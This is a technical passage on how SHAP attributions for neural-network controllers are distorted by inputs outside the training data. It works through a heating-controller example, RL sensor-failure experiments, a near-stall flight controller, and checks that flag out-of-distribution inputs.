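Neural networks can extrapolate some functions accurately. The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, and a ReLU network trained on data that include the corner between them continues both almost without error. Rocha and colleagues conclude that extrapolation works when the network can represent the true rule exactly and the training data cover all its corners. A controller can therefore still produce a sensible action for an unfamiliar input.

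In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. Across eight datasets, predictions often moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was close to the best single prediction for the training data if the input is ignored. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to layers that keep internal signals or outputs within bounds. A network with few inputs and no such layers tends to diverge.

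SHAP values are distorted both when a network's output diverges in unfamiliar states and when it falls back on a constant. A diverging network soon drives a heating output to 0 or 1, so the averages that SHAP computes include many actions at these limits. A network that falls back on a constant makes the inputs look equally important. If every partly known state of the heating controller returned the average output of 0.425, the Shapley formula would give each input half of the 0.225 difference between the explained output and that average, or 0.1125, regardless of how the controller normally uses the inputs. These attributions would look ordinary, so the distortion is harder to notice than with a diverging network.

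This evidence applies only partly to mixed inputs, because most of these experiments use readings outside their usual range. Mixed inputs usually keep each reading within its range but combine readings in new ways. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data, is a better boundary than the separate ranges. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds that a critic network's estimates are much harder to control for actions outside the hull than for unfamiliar ones inside it. In the heating example, all four unlogged mixed inputs lie outside the log's convex hull, although each of their readings appears in the log.

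An experiment by Witty and colleagues is closer to the case of mixed inputs. They trained a network to play Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in line segments on a grid, and then started it from its usual position with one segment already filled in. This should have made the game slightly easier, but the reward fell by a factor of about ten. The network read raw pixels and dates from 2018, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen to a current controller with a few sensors. The experiment does show that one new combination of familiar elements can sharply reduce a network's performance.

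Designers can influence how a controller behaves outside its training states. *Explore-Go* (2024) recommends training on as many reachable states as possible, because the policy is then less likely to exploit correlations that hold only in training. *XQCfD* (2026) starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. It notes that this policy's behaviour is undefined outside the demonstrations, and uses a network designed to choose evenly among actions there. If SHAP queried the network in those states, the even choice would be another fallback constant.

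### A fault in the explanation or a warning about the controller

An operator given the second controller's marginal attributions would read that freezing weather lowered the heating output by 0.0625. This figure comes from a comparison with mild days on which the room was a degree too cold and the heating ran at full output. No such days occurred, so the figure is misleading as an explanation of this morning's 65% output. Beechey and colleagues call this kind of result uninterpretable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation".

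Yet the attribution also reflects a real difference between the controllers. If someone leaves a door open when it is 10 °C outside and the room cools by a degree, the second controller will switch to full output, whereas the first would set it to 0.45. Neither the log nor the conditional attributions show this difference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* credits marginal SHAP with isolating the model's response to particular inputs, which here includes behaviour an engineer would want to know about before mild weather.

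Removing the least plausible input, (1, 20), helps to distinguish between the two interpretations. Without it, the second controller's attributions are 0.267 and −0.042, so the weather's negative attribution doesn't depend on a physically impossible state. The house can't be in state (1, 20), but a stuck thermometer could still report it.

However, a controller can make errors outside the logged states without producing an odd attribution. For example, a third controller could match the log but return 0.70 at (1, 10) and 0 at (1, 20). The two errors would cancel in the average, giving marginal attributions of 0.125 and 0.10, the same as for the first controller. The actions on the individual mixed inputs are more informative, and KernelSHAP has already computed them. The negative attribution is therefore useful if it leads the engineer to look at those actions, but it is wrong to present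 it as the reason for a logged decision. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead, a problem that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) examines.

### Losing an input that seemed unimportant

A failed sensor takes the controller outside its usual states. Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether an input's SHAP importance in normal operation predicts how much performance drops when its sensor fails. To measure importance, they averaged the input's absolute attributions over 1,000 states, divided by the standard deviation of the action, and averaged over the motors. They then ran each controller for 100 episodes with that input fixed at its mean and recorded the return (total reward per episode).

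| Task | Correlation of importance with return | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | −0.557 | 31% |
| Half-cheetah | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | −0.036 | 0.1% |

A negative correlation means that hiding a more important input tends to lower the return further. The correlation is strong for the swimmer and the lander, though each is calculated from only eight inputs. It is weak for the walker, ant and half-cheetah, and absent for the one-legged hopper, where hiding any input caused almost the same large drop in return.

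Engelhardt and colleagues tested whether the hopping task needs every input by training new hopper controllers, each with one input set to zero from the start. None matched the original return of about 3,660, but most reached around 3,000 or more. The exceptions were the controllers trained without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. A new controller can therefore learn to do without most single inputs, but a controller that has already learned to rely on an input cannot.

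When a model does worse without an input, the cause may be the unfamiliar replacement value rather than the missing information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends retraining without that input as a control. Retraining doesn't completely separate the two causes, because the new controller can also learn to infer the missing reading from the others.

Videos of the episodes with low importance and low return showed robots falling over or leaving the simulation's "healthy" range of positions. SHAP measures how far an input moves the action in states the robot normally visits, but not how a slightly wrong action can lead to a slightly worse state, and so on until the robot falls. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that unstable tasks suffer most, because a hopper, unlike a swimmer, can fall irreversibly.

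The heating controller shows how the less important input can be the more dangerous one to lose. Over the four logged states, the mean absolute attribution is 0.125 for the indoor shortfall and 0.20 for the outdoor temperature. Now fix each reading at its mean while it is 0 °C outside, and assume that the house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature:

- With the outdoor reading stuck at 5 °C, the heating starts too low, but the controller notices the room cooling and compensates. The room settles about 1.4 degrees below its set-point, compared with 1 degree normally.
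- With the shortfall stuck at 0.5 degrees, the output stays at 0.525, however cold the room gets. The room settles about 4.7 degrees below its set-point.

The indoor reading ranks low because good control keeps it steady, and without the reading that control is gone.

Testing one input at a time can also miss failures. Engelhardt and colleagues report that hiding several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when hiding each alone did little harm. An average return can conceal a failure too. Without the angle of its front tip, the swimmer either did very well or came to a standstill, depending on whether it guessed correctly which side the tip was on. To find out whether a sensor can fail safely, an engineer has to simulate its failure, alone and in combination with others, and look at the worst episodes.

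### A flight controller near the stall

de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, applied SHAP in a part of flight where aircraft respond in strongly nonlinear ways. Their controller flew a simulated Cessna Citation and kept learning as it flew. In two manoeuvres it followed a changing pitch rate just above stall speed, where the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) comes close to the point at which lift breaks down. In the other, it followed a changing roll rate while flying with 13 degrees of sideslip, meaning that the air met the aircraft from one side.

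Training took 500 to 1,000 seconds of simulated flight, compared with about 60 seconds in ordinary conditions. For each manoeuvre, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen chose a stretch where the network's weights varied by less than 10% of the largest weight, froze the weights at the midpoint, and took 200 background states from the same stretch. The attributions formed almost straight lines when plotted against each input, which suggested that the controller had learned a simple linear rule.

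De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen then checked this by adding the lines together to form a linear controller and comparing its commands with those recorded in flight. The match was close for the roll manoeuvre but poor for both pitch manoeuvres. Dividing the flights into shorter stretches, each with its own frozen weights, improved the match and gave lines with different slopes. They conclude that the controller kept adjusting a nearly linear rule, apart from some curvature during stall recoveries. That is plausible, though several sets of lines will follow almost any curve better than one set. Running the frozen network on the whole stretch would have shown directly how much of the mismatch came from the changing weights.

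The study cannot show how SHAP performs in conditions unfamiliar to the controller. Flight near the stall is unusual for an aircraft, but this controller was trained there, and the background data came from there too. Testing SHAP in unfamiliar conditions would require training a controller only in ordinary flight, freezing it, and then explaining its commands near the stall.

The target sideslip angle was 13 degrees in every state, so its attribution would have been zero for any controller. The zero attribution therefore doesn't support de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's inference that the controller holds the angle without relying on its target. Their reconstruction check is still worth copying. Attributions always add up to the frozen network's action, so only a comparison with recorded commands can show that the network has since changed.

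### Checking for altered inputs outside the data

An engineer can save every altered input on its way to the controller and measure how far each lies from the nearest recorded state. The readings need a common scale first, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation in the log. In the heating log, every state is 0.89 such units from its nearest neighbour, so 0.9 is a natural threshold. The checks disagree about the eight mixed inputs:

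| Check | Mixed inputs flagged | Share outside |
|---|---|---|
| Is each reading within its logged range? | none | 0% |
| Is the nearest logged state within 0.9 units? | (1, 20) | 12.5% |
| Is the input inside the convex hull of the log? | (1, 20), (1, 10) and (0, 0) twice | 50% |

The range check is the easiest to run but misses everything here. The distance check misses (1, 10), where the second controller's behaviour matters most, because four states are too few to show where the gaps in the data are. It can also fail with a long log. If two outdoor thermometers disagree by 3 °C, the distance is only about a quarter of a unit, but the disagreement may still trigger a controller's fault response. The convex hull check instead misses gaps in the middle of the data, because the hull includes them.

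A share of 50% doesn't mean that half of the explanation is wrong. The first controller, for example, responds sensibly to all the flagged inputs. In one test by Rocha and colleagues, the training data determined the right answer for 56.3% of distant inputs once a model had found the exact rule, yet distance-based measures marked those same inputs as the most uncertain. Engineers can use distance to choose which inputs to check, but they still have to examine the controller's actions. Measuring distance to the training records, if they are available, is also useful because an input missing from the operating log may have been common in training.

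Another check is to recompute the attributions with a second background. With the two cold days as background, both heating controllers get the same attributions, 0 for the room and −0.10 for the weather, because mixing these states produces no unlogged inputs. With the two mild days, the first controller gets 0.25 for the room and 0.30 for the weather, while the second gets 0.575 and −0.025. The disagreement between the controllers therefore comes from the mild days.

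In practice there is only one controller, and its attributions will change with the background because they are measured against it. Comparing attributions from two backgrounds is most useful when both come from similar conditions, such as two weeks with the same weather, because a large change then needs an explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence, since neither week might have included an open door.

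None of this is possible later unless someone has kept the reference data. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the reference distribution, the number of samples, the definition of an absent input, the random seeds and the known failure modes. For a controller, the record should also include the network version, the dates of the log, the policy in control at the time, and the share of altered inputs that fell outside the states the controller was trained or operated in. With this record, another engineer can repeat and question the explanation, but the background data may still be unsuitable.

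### When probing outside is legitimate

Unfamiliar inputs are appropriate for finding out how the controller would respond to them. Bezold and colleagues said that their sweeps used extreme, hand-crafted inputs absent from training, and they judged the resulting commands directly. Such inputs become a problem when an explanation averages over them and an operator takes the result as the reason for a routine action.

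A stress test is most convincing if its states could really occur, and Witty and colleagues describe ways to produce such states. One can let the controller run normally, force a few random actions and then hand control back, or start it from a state that a person or another controller has reached. The system reaches these states through its own dynamics, so they contain no impossible combinations of readings. For states that no policy would reach, Witty and colleagues change the simulator, for example by adding or removing an object. Tests of sensor faults are an exception and should include impossible combinations, because a stuck thermometer produces readings that could not occur together in the house.

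An engineer could follow up the second heating controller's odd attribution by simulating a day at 10 °C with a door open. The heating would go to full output once the room was 0.98 °C below its set-point, and the engineer could then decide whether that is a sensible way to rewarm a room or a waste of heat.
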